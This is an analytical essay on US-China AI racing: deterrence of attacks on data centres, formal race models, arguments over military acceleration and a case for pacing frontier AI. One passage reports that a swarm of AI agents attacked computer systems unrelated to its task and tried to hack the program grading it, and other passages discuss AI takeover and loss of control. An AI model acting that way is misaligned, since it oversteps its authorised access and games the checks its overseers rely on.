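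The exercise seems worth running because it could reveal disagreements before a crisis. In the Two Moonshots game of Predd and colleagues, participants gave very different advice depending on what they thought AGI was. A new game should include a Chinese side, which that one lacked, because Beijing may not see an intervention as limited even if Washington does. The players should also be given ambiguous evidence, because it may be unclear whether China has reached AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja consider "AGI" too empty a term to serve as a red line.

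### Three ways to avert an attack

A state that leads in AI can also try to discourage others from attacking it. Mueller describes three approaches. Protecting the programme lowers the attacker's chance of success, threatening retaliation raises the losses it can expect, and reassuring the rival raises the value it places on holding back. These are the three quantities in the basic inequality of deterrence that a defender can influence.

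The table uses the numbers from the earlier example, in which success is worth 100 to the attacker. Fear of the leader's future power has already cut the value of holding back from 25 to 10.

| What the leader does | Chance of success | Attacker's losses | Value of attacking | Value of holding back | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 30 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Protects its programme | 35% | 30 | 5 | 10 | No |
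| Threatens retaliation | 50% | 45 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Reassures the rival | 50% | 30 | 20 | 25 | No |
| Protects, but frightens the rival | 35% | 30 | 5 | 0 | Yes |

Any of the three can work alone. The last row shows how protection can fail. If the rival believes the leader is hardening its data centres so that nobody can stop it from dominating the world, the rival may attack even though an attack is less likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against heavy protection, which Mueller counts as one way to avert an attack.

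The risk of provoking an attack depends largely on when the leader builds its defences. If the defences take a year to finish, a frightened rival's attack has a 50 per cent chance of success now but only 35 per cent later, so the rival has a reason to attack soon. The same work would have been safer earlier, when the rival still valued holding back at 25 and attacking was not worthwhile even with a 50 per cent chance of success. Protection against thieves and ordinary hackers is also less alarming than moving a whole programme underground, and it is useful whatever China decides to do.

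### Data centres as targets

Data centres already need protection from physical attack. On 1 March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage and power interruptions. Fire-suppression systems also caused water damage. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had hit the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

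The attack shows that a government will strike commercial data centres in wartime and that fairly cheap weapons can damage them. It is weak evidence for MAIM, because Iran was already at war, has no nuclear weapons, and was not trying to stop an AI project. China would take a far greater risk by attacking an American data centre in peacetime.

An attacker may face less risk if the data centre is outside its rival's territory. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Companies have good commercial reasons to build there, including plentiful energy, quick permits and investment from Gulf governments, while some American counties have halted new construction and some state legislatures are considering doing the same. But an attacker might think an attack in the Gulf was less likely to start a nuclear war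 than one on Texas. The more valuable the site, however, the harder it would be for Washington not to respond.

Brookings says defences such as reinforced buildings, jamming and air-defence systems are costly and may be unreliable against sustained attacks by cheap drones. A host government can promise to respect American property, but it can't guarantee that a third country won't bomb the site. Washington might also have to promise to defend the host, and the host would gain leverage because moving the computers would be expensive.

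It therefore makes sense to decide separately what each site should do. Computers that answer users' questions work better near those users, but developers can train a model almost anywhere. A company could serve customers in the Gulf from local data centres and keep its most advanced training in the United States. An attack on those data centres could still interrupt a valuable service, but would do little to prevent an American AGI. Keeping copies of important models and spare capacity at several sites would further reduce what an attacker could gain.

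### Threats and reassurance

A threat to retaliate is most believable when an attack is open and causes obvious damage. China could hardly expect to bomb a data centre in Virginia without a response. Covert sabotage is harder to deter because the attacker may not be identified. If the United States has only a 40 per cent chance of identifying the saboteur and would then do 50 units of damage, the attacker's expected loss is 20, and it is lower still if the attacker doubts that Washington would respond to a cyberattack with force. Stokes's view that sabotage by hacking might not provoke large-scale retaliation applies to attacks on American AI as well as Chinese AI. To prevent covert attacks, the leader therefore has to rely more on protection and less on threats than it does for open ones.

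Reassurance is the only one of the three approaches that reduces a rival's wish to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja are pessimistic about promises alone. Because of the commitment problem, they expect that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for instance. Still, CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. That channel could at least help each side explain an alarming event before the other reacts.

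The leader can make a promise more believable by giving up something it would need to break that promise. If Beijing's greatest fear is that American AI will make China's nuclear weapons useless, Washington could refrain from building the thousands of interceptors it would need to stop a Chinese retaliation. China would see any construction years in advance. A promise not to use AI to look for China's submarines and missile launchers would be less convincing, because Beijing could not check it. MIRI also suggests offering a share of the benefits of AI. A rival already receiving them would have something to lose by attacking, though it would still have to trust the leader to keep sharing once the leader no longer needed to.

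## What formal models say about racing

A rival that expects a share of AI's benefits has less reason to attack and less reason to race. Formal models can show how large that share would have to be and what else might slow a race. They can also help show whether a state with a comfortable lead can be careful without losing the race. Nobody has fitted these models to data on AI, so their numbers illustrate how an argument works and are not forecasts.

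### Arms races that settle and arms races that don't

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, who wanted to understand what had led to the two world wars, described an arms race with a pair of equations. If one state has arms x and its rival has arms y, the first state's arms grow each year by

k·y − a·x + g.

Here k is how strongly the state reacts to its rival's arms, and a is the burden of maintaining its own. The constant g is a motive to arm, such as an old grievance, that would remain even if the rival had no arms. The rival's equation has the same form.

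Suppose both states have a burden of 0.5 and a push of 1. If their reaction is 0.3, each state's arms stop growing at 5, because 0.3 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 + 1 = 0. If their reaction is 0.6, their arms never stop growing, because whenever both add a unit of arms, the pressure to arm rises by 0.6 and the burden by only 0.5. The table shows each state's arms if both start from zero.

| Years | Reaction 0.3 | Reaction 0.6 |
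|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 64 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 536 |

Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, explain that, in general, the race settles if the product of the two states' burdens exceeds the product of their reactions. If the product of the reactions is larger, the race is "unbounded", meaning that arms grow without limit. One restrained state can therefore stop a race that its rival would have kept going. If one state's reaction is 0.6 and the other's is 0.3, they settle at about 16 and 11, which is high but finite.

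A state that expands as fast as it can, whatever its rival does, no longer follows Richardson's equation. If it doubles its arms every year, a rival with a burden of 0.5 and a reaction of 0.3 eventually doubles its own every year too, with about a quarter as many arms. The first state keeps its lead, but neither state's arms reach a stable level.

Delayed reactions can also destabilize a race that would otherwise settle. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay for gathering intelligence, debating and building factories. With burdens of 0.5 and reactions of 0.3, a delay of more than about two years makes the lead swing back and forth by growing amounts, because each side keeps responding to out-of-date information.

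Rapid growth in compute doesn't prove that the United States and China are in an unbounded race, because companies build most data centres for paying customers. In Richardson's terms, that demand is a growing push to build that doesn't depend on what a rival does. Arms races also don't always end in war, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes the evidence linking the two as mixed. Richardson found that rapid arming and war tended to go together, but later research found no such link for races involving nuclear build-ups.

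### Whether two countries can hold back

Richardson's states react mechanically and never consider what their rival will do next. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use game theory to study two countries that do. Each chooses either to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by doing less to reduce its risks. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Both countries lose c if either accelerates, because an accident or a loss of control could harm everyone.

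The table gives the payoffs when A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 per cent.

| What the countries do | Danger c = 10 | Danger c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 74 for it, 26 for the other | 54 for it, 6 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the danger is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When the danger is 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. Mutual restraint becomes stable when

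(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. Here it is 0.3 × 80 = 24.

Even then, restraint requires trust. A country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, since holding back would get it 6 instead of 30. With a danger of 30, it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 80 per cent likely to do the same. With a danger of 48, 50 per cent is enough. Abraham and colleagues therefore think it is important that each country can check what the other is doing.

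This need for trust comes from assuming that one accelerating country creates the whole danger, so a second adds none. If each country created half the danger, a country's best choice would no longer depend on what its rival does. It should hold back if the full danger is above 48 and accelerate if it is below.

If the follower can copy the leader within months, its reward, B, might be 80 instead of 20. Accelerating alone would then gain a country only 6, and a danger of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable. Easy copying makes a lead a doubtful deterrent, but it also makes racing less tempting.

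In a longer version of the game, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and the countries earn ordinary returns from their AI in the meantime. Restraint can then be stable even when the danger is only 10, if careful development earns enough more in each round than accelerating alone does. It has to earn about 1.6 more if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and 14 more if the chance is 50 per cent, so restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. A threat to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats can help, provided each side would notice the cheating.

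*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a contest between the United States and China in stages. In the first game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the contest less stable. The outlook improves when Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate on stopping the spread of AGI.

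The wonder weapons may explain why the two studies' results differ on repetition. Repeated play encourages restraint because a country that cheats can expect punishment later, but a weapon that settled the contest at once would remove that punishment.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

Abraham and colleagues argue that a large enough shared danger can make restraint stable. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the size of the danger does not affect when states deploy AGI.

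Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it and π the chance that it does what its makers want. If it doesn't, each state loses D. The state that deploys first can expect

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the state that waits can expect

−(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state deploys first if V is greater than I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be.

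Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where π is the chance of destroying all the rival's weapons. A state that holds back in a nuclear standoff survives, so waiting is worth 0. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize has to be at least this large:

| Decision | π = 90% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy AGI first | 11 | 20 |
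| Launch a nuclear first strike | 122 | 1,020 |

If D were 2,000, the second row would rise to 233 and 2,020, but the first would stay the same.

Tan uses "suicide region" for cases in which states deploy AGI even though they expect a loss. Suppose π is 90 per cent and the prize is 50. Deploying is worth 45 − 100 − 10 = −65, but letting the rival deploy is worth −100. Each state therefore tries to deploy first, although both would be better off if neither did.

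This result depends on Tan's assumption that if a state waits, its rival will deploy with the same chance of catastrophe. But waiting might halve that chance from 10 to 5 per cent, because the rival might wait too or safety researchers would have more time. The expected loss from waiting would then be 50 instead of 100, and the prize needed to justify deploying would rise from 11 to 67. If D were 2,000, the prize would have to be 122, so the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

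Tan's contrast between AGI and nuclear weapons therefore depends mainly on whether the rival is certain to act. A government that was sure an enemy was about to launch its missiles would also discount much of the harm of nuclear war when deciding whether to strike first. Schelling stressed assurance for the same reason.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two companies that choose how fast to develop AI. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company's AI is beyond what safety research can handle, so pausing reduces the danger by letting safety research catch up. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, and the companies pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

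Suppose racing made both companies' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than pacing would. Both would then gain from pacing if racing brought more than about a 10 per cent chance of disaster a year. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a government's estimate of the danger matters a great deal, contrary to Tan's conclusion.

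Tan's main case also assumes that the follower gets nothing. If it gets a share S of the prize, the value needed to justify deploying first becomes

I/((1 − 2S)π).

With π at 90 per cent, giving the follower a quarter share doubles this value from 11 to 22, and a 40 per cent share raises it to 56. With an equal split, nobody gains by going first. Assuming a share of zero is hard to defend for AI today, because followers have stayed within months of the leaders and a nuclear-armed follower can resist many of a leader's demands. But a modest share doesn't make states much more cautious. In this example, the follower would need about 48 per cent for states to wait as long as a planner who counted both countries' losses would want. States would also have to trust the winner to hand over that share, which is the commitment problem again.

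Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each state thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose a state puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if it deploys first and 20 per cent if its rival does. With D at 1,000, going first reduces its expected loss by 100 and costs 10, so it would deploy AGI even if AGI were worth nothing. Someone who shared Drexel's worry about China's safety culture could reason this way, and so could a Chinese official with the same worry about American companies.

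### How the gap affects caution

Tan's main model has two equally capable states. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had earlier asked what happens when one developer is ahead. Each developer has a certain ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Its score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score always wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster. A developer's enmity, e, measures how much it minds losing. At 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

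Suppose the leader's ability is greater by Δ and it takes care s. To overtake it, the follower has to reduce its own care to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake if losing is worth at least as much as winning, so the most care the leader can safely take is

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1.

In these units, a gap of 1 is as much progress as a developer could gain by dropping every precaution. The table shows the chance of disaster for different leads, assuming that dropping every precaution would save six months.

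| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83% | 67% |
| 3 months | 50% | 0% |
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |

A developer with a wide lead is careful because its rival can't catch up by skimping on safety. When the gap is narrow, both developers are reckless if skimping could change who wins and losing would be nearly as bad as disaster. The relevant gap is between the first two developers, so a large American lead over China would not let the leading American company relax if another American company were a month behind it.

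*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds luck and allows catastrophe to be worse than losing. Two states are trying to build superintelligence. Each can pause, which is safe, or race, which brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a rival that has paused is worth 0.15 units of capability.

If the loser gets nothing and luck plays a fairly small part, their formulas give the following stable outcomes, where a safe win is worth 1.

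| Cost of catastrophe | No gap | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause. Racing would raise it only to 97 per cent, so the leader has little reason to take the risk. The follower can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses.

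The gap can therefore help or hurt. If catastrophe would mean a loss of 5, the gap removes the need for trust, because the leader will pause whatever the follower does. If the loss would be 2, two equal states that trusted each other could both pause, but in an unequal pair the follower would race. Even then, the leader's pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from the 15 per cent expected if both raced to 38 per cent of that, or about 6 per cent.

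Restraint is easier when the winner gains less over the loser. If the loser of a safe race got half as much as the winner, two equal states would each pause, whatever the other did, once the harm from a catastrophe exceeded about 3.9. If the loser got nothing, the harm would have to exceed 8.9.

In both of these models, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that states take less care if the loser's AI can cause one too, because a state's own caution then protects it less. In their simplest case, with enmity at its maximum, each state takes half as much care when both states' precautions count equally as when only the winner's count.

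A follower may also behave differently when it has time to catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a fairly capable follower facing a bitter rival will gamble on risky technology, and that the danger falls if it catches up. If the two are only moderately hostile, or if the follower is weak, the follower uses risky technology only after catching up. Closing the gap therefore makes some races more dangerous and others safer, depending on how much the follower fears losing and whether it still has a realistic chance of winning.

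The size of the gap also affects whether rivals can make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* considers a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The paper concludes that when the rewards of leading are high, such rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is within a certain range.

These gaps are in the ability to build the technology, and a lead in chips provides only part of that ability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its pace. On that assumption, America's sevenfold advantage in compute would make its research about 2.6 times as fast as China's if the two countries had equally advanced AI and used the same share of their compute for research.

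### What rivals know about each other

A developer can respond to a gap only if it knows the gap exists. Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which each developer knows nobody's ability, only its own, or everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case with two developers. Ability matters more relative to cutting corners when the range of abilities is wider.

| Enmity | Range of ability | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
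|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a developer that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Learning a rival's ability can reduce risk-taking if the developers turn out to be far apart, or increase it if they turn out to be close.

The highest score always wins in this model, which makes close races especially dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect who wins, and find that public knowledge of abilities is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In their main example, the two are equally risky when a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. If the same lead gives a lower chance, public knowledge makes the race safer.

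The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can increase risk. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles of its own. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 of these missiles, when the United States had 40.

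The boast may well have started the American build-up, but it can't explain all of it. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues use such cases to illustrate their model, not to test it.

Fudenberg and Koh find that delays between building an AI model and releasing it make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before the other responds. This gives companies a reason to disclose what their unreleased models can do, although Armstrong and colleagues show that knowing a rival is close can be dangerous.

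Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, when each side can see that the other is years from AGI. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a follower that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system rather than lose everything. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a guaranteed share of the prize for the follower.

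## The case for and against unlimited acceleration of military computing

The American and Chinese governments are deciding how fast to build up military AI and computing power, with no reliable monitoring or guaranteed share of the gains yet in place. One option is unlimited acceleration, which means expanding both as fast as money, chips and electricity allow, with no ceiling and no agreed condition for stopping. Few officials would describe their own policy that way, but some of their arguments would justify it.

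### What the two governments are doing

The American government talks openly about a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, and a commission set up by Congress that in 2024 proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims to give the armed forces the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release. He wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't always do what its makers intend.

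The Pentagon's budget for military computing is fairly modest. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, most of it for drones. That is just over 1 per cent of its total request, and about a twentieth of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025. The Pentagon signed contracts that year worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. President Trump also ordered the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to build an AI platform on its supercomputers for science and national security. The armed forces mostly use computing power that companies built for other customers, so military spending is a poor guide to how much they could use in a war.

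China publishes less. Its official military budget rose by 7.2 per cent in 2025 to about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion), but Beijing doesn't say how much of that pays for AI. The Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 call for more "intelligentised" armed forces, the Chinese term for forces that rely heavily on AI. The main civilian policy, AI Plus, sets no date for AGI but aims for AI use among people and businesses to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

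Both programmes face limits. Congress votes on the Pentagon's budget every year, and China cannot get as many advanced chips as it wants. But neither government chose these limits. None of the documents above sets a ceiling on military compute or specifies what would make the government stop.

American rhetoric comes closer to endorsing unlimited acceleration than Chinese rhetoric does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. CNAS reached a similar view after studying Chinese policy. These findings are better evidence of China's stated priorities and visible spending than of what its armed forces are doing, because outsiders could miss a secret military programme.

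### Whether speed reduces uncertainty

Sarah Kreps makes an unusual argument for speed in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the main danger is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals can do and may fight because they guess wrong. She argues that a faster race would shorten that period. She also wants the race to be more transparent, so that governments form similar expectations about what is coming.

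Suppose the uncertainty creates a 2 per cent risk of war each year. The total risk is then about 26 per cent over 15 years but only 10 per cent over 5. But if rushing raises the yearly risk to 6 per cent, the total over 5 years is about 27 per cent, so going faster does not reduce the risk. In this example, Kreps is right if going three times as fast makes each year less than about three times as dangerous.

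The argument was stronger under her assumption that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If AGI is only two years away, reaching it in one year would cut the total risk from about 4 per cent to 2 per cent, and even a small increase in accidents could outweigh that reduction.

Kreps's condition about transparency is also hard to meet in a military programme. Armed forces keep their best systems secret so that an enemy can't prepare for them, and a government that thinks it is in a race has more reason to do so. The collection's editors note that competitive pressure may make transparency and shared understanding less likely. A fast and secret race would shorten the uncertain period but make it more confusing. Her argument therefore supports faster development only if it comes with inspections or disclosure, which an unlimited military build-up doesn't include.

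### A rival that will not stop

A more common argument is that restraint is pointless because China will carry on anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning behind it in four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else.
- It matters a great deal to a country who gets that power.
- Some other country is racing or probably will.

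In one part of the paper, they accept all four for the sake of argument and still oppose racing because of the danger to the winner. They later question the second and fourth.

They model the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's payoff is 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think a country's own choice affects what its opponent does.

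We can use the same numbers to see how large that effect has to be. Suppose China is 90 per cent likely to race if the United States does. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 to the United States. If American restraint would cut the chance to 20 per cent, holding back is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If restraint would cut it only to 40 per cent, holding back is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Holding back is better than racing only if it would cut the chance to below about 27 per cent.

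The argument about an unstoppable rival therefore depends on how much Beijing responds to Washington. There is some evidence that it would, since China has so far put more effort into using AI than into reaching AGI first. But its government also wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, for reasons largely unrelated to American military programmes, and a Chinese leader might treat American restraint as a chance to catch up. It seems reasonable to reject the claim that China is certain to race, but it is much harder to be confident that, without some kind of agreement, its chance of racing would fall below 27 per cent.

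Even if China does race, that doesn't justify doing everything faster. A state can respond by repairing its networks, hiding its missile launchers or building more drones without rushing to develop a more capable model. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks what it needs to lead in. A Chinese model that scored one point higher on a mathematics test probably wouldn't be a serious threat, but a system that could break into American weapons without being detected by American defenders would be.

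### Using a lead to buy time

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States needed a healthy lead partly for safety. A lead of a year or two would let it slow down when its systems became dangerous and make them safe, but with only two months it would have to press on. The formal models of racing give this some support, because in them a developer with a wide lead can be careful without being overtaken.

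Two years later, the lead is about three months, closer to the shorter of those figures, and moving faster may not widen it if followers keep copying the leader. A government also has to be willing to use its lead to pause. Officials who believe that China would dominate the world by getting ahead will find it hard to pause just when their systems become powerful enough to justify it.

A related argument is that safety research needs advanced AI. Researchers can't learn how highly capable systems deceive people by studying systems that are unable to, and capable systems can also help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this among the better arguments for speed, since slowing AI would also slow safety research.

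In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses similar reasoning to argue for slowing down. He says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then, but that extra time would be useful now that models are capable enough to study. This seems right, and it means that the earlier argument for acceleration was not wrong but has become much weaker.

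### Accidents, war and loss of control

Miles Brundage, in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Brundage says companies are already doing this, and expects the consequences to get worse as AI makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier to produce. Weak security can also defeat the purpose of a race, because a rival can catch up by stealing the leader's model.

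According to Amodei, in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet, and says that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. An armed force that adopts new models within 30 days of release has little time to find out whether they behave like this.

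The best reply is that competition can also reward caution. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts good safety practices attracts talented staff and its competitors copy it. Commanders also have reason to want reliable systems, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target is a danger to its owner. But customers and job applicants can see much less of a classified programme than of a company's work, so the pressure to be careful is probably weaker in classified programmes.

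Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that AI could cause a catastrophe in many separate ways. They define a catastrophe as an event as bad as the deaths of 100 million people. AI might seize power, or a group might use it to do so. Fear of AGI might cause a preventive war. Rapid disruption might gradually break down the institutions that society depends on, or people might hand over so much authority to AI that they lose control without a dramatic takeover.

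If each of these five risks had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 per cent. Eliminating one would only reduce that to about 19 per cent. The figures are illustrative, and the risks are unlikely to be fully independent, since a government that is careless about one is probably careless about others. Still, the calculation shows why solving the problem of AI takeover would not be enough to make racing safe.

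Rendall and colleagues instead divide the dangers into the risks of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. They think the first two are familiar from past arms races. A state may lose the race, and racing may push governments to automate nuclear decisions or make them unsure who is stronger. If one side secretly disabled the other's weapons with a cyberattack, both could enter a war expecting to win. The third risk has no close precedent, because AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, could pursue goals of its own.

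The same paper lists ways AGI might reduce the risk of war, such as monitoring arms control agreements or helping leaders avoid mistakes in a crisis. These benefits don't require anybody to be first. Supporters of racing can answer that if someone is going to control AGI, they would prefer it to be a democracy. That is a serious argument, but it is much weaker if the race makes it more likely that nobody controls AGI at all.

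### Targeting in the Iran war

Military computing can also become too fast for the people who are supposed to check it. Maven, a system built by the American company Palantir, uses AI to help identify targets from satellite images and other intelligence. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Newsweek reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours in the war that began on 28 February.

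Suppose 20 analysts are checking targets at any moment. With 1,000 targets a day, they have about 29 minutes for each. With 5,000, they have less than six. If 99 per cent of the targets are correct, the larger number also means 50 mistakes a day instead of 10. A human approves every strike in both cases, but is much less likely to catch an error at the higher rate.

One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The Next Web reported that Maven was running Anthropic's Claude at the time. It also reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final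 decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

If the intelligence was out of date, a human team working without AI might have made the same mistake. Human planners have bombed the wrong buildings before, and an AI system could help prevent this by comparing each target with recent images and flagging schools. The case therefore can't show that AI makes targeting less accurate, but it does show why faster targeting needs a matching investment in checking. An analyst with more time might have noticed that the information was old. Managers who measure a programme's success by targets per day have little reason to invest in checking.

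### Whether arms build-ups lead to war

Critics of acceleration often say that arms races end in war. The political scientist Michael Wallace tested this in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), using 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. He found that disputes almost always led to war when they followed an arms race and hardly ever did otherwise. In 1983, Paul Diehl repeated the test with different rules and found a much smaller difference.

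| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 disputes (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 disputes (25%) | 10 of 74 disputes (14%) |

The results differ largely because Wallace and Diehl counted differently. Wallace treated the world wars as many separate wars between pairs of countries, so a few large events supplied much of the evidence. Wallace's method could also count an arms race when only one side was arming quickly. Diehl combined the linked disputes and counted an arms race only when both sides were building up. If arms races had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one Diehl found would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

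Later studies have revived part of Wallace's finding. Susan Sample found that build-ups made disputes between major powers more likely to end in war before 1945, but not afterwards. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Gibler, Rider and Hutchison looked at long-standing rivals instead of starting with disputes, and found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars. Their approach has an important advantage because studies that begin with disputes can miss cases in which a build-up deterred a challenge and no dispute occurred.

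None of this proves that arms races cause wars, because hostile states are more likely both to arm and to fight. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, 200 are between bitter rivals. Half of these 200 end in war, and 80 per cent are preceded by an arms race. Of the other 800, 5 per cent end in war and 10 per cent are preceded by an arms race. Even if arms races have no effect on the chance of war within either group, 35 per cent of the disputes with an arms race end in war, compared with 7 per cent of those without one.

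Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing rivals with similar histories, but they can't measure everything that makes two governments expect a war. No past build-up closely resembles one in which companies own most of the equipment and use it mainly to serve customers. Researchers have enough evidence to reject the idea that arming is reliably safe, but not enough to estimate how much a faster AI programme would raise the risk of war between two nuclear-armed states.

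### Slowing by the size of the lead

Amodei proposes a course between unlimited acceleration and a halt. In his September essay, he gives two reasons for slowing the improvement of models: AI has begun to do much of the work of building its successors, which has sped up progress, and the OpenAI incident showed what poorly controlled agents might do. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

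The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as banks do with some government supervisors. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent they can verify compliance.

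Competition with China limits how far the first two steps can go. As Bauschard explains, Amodei thinks developers in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. Amodei believes a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, because China might either lose control of its AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily.

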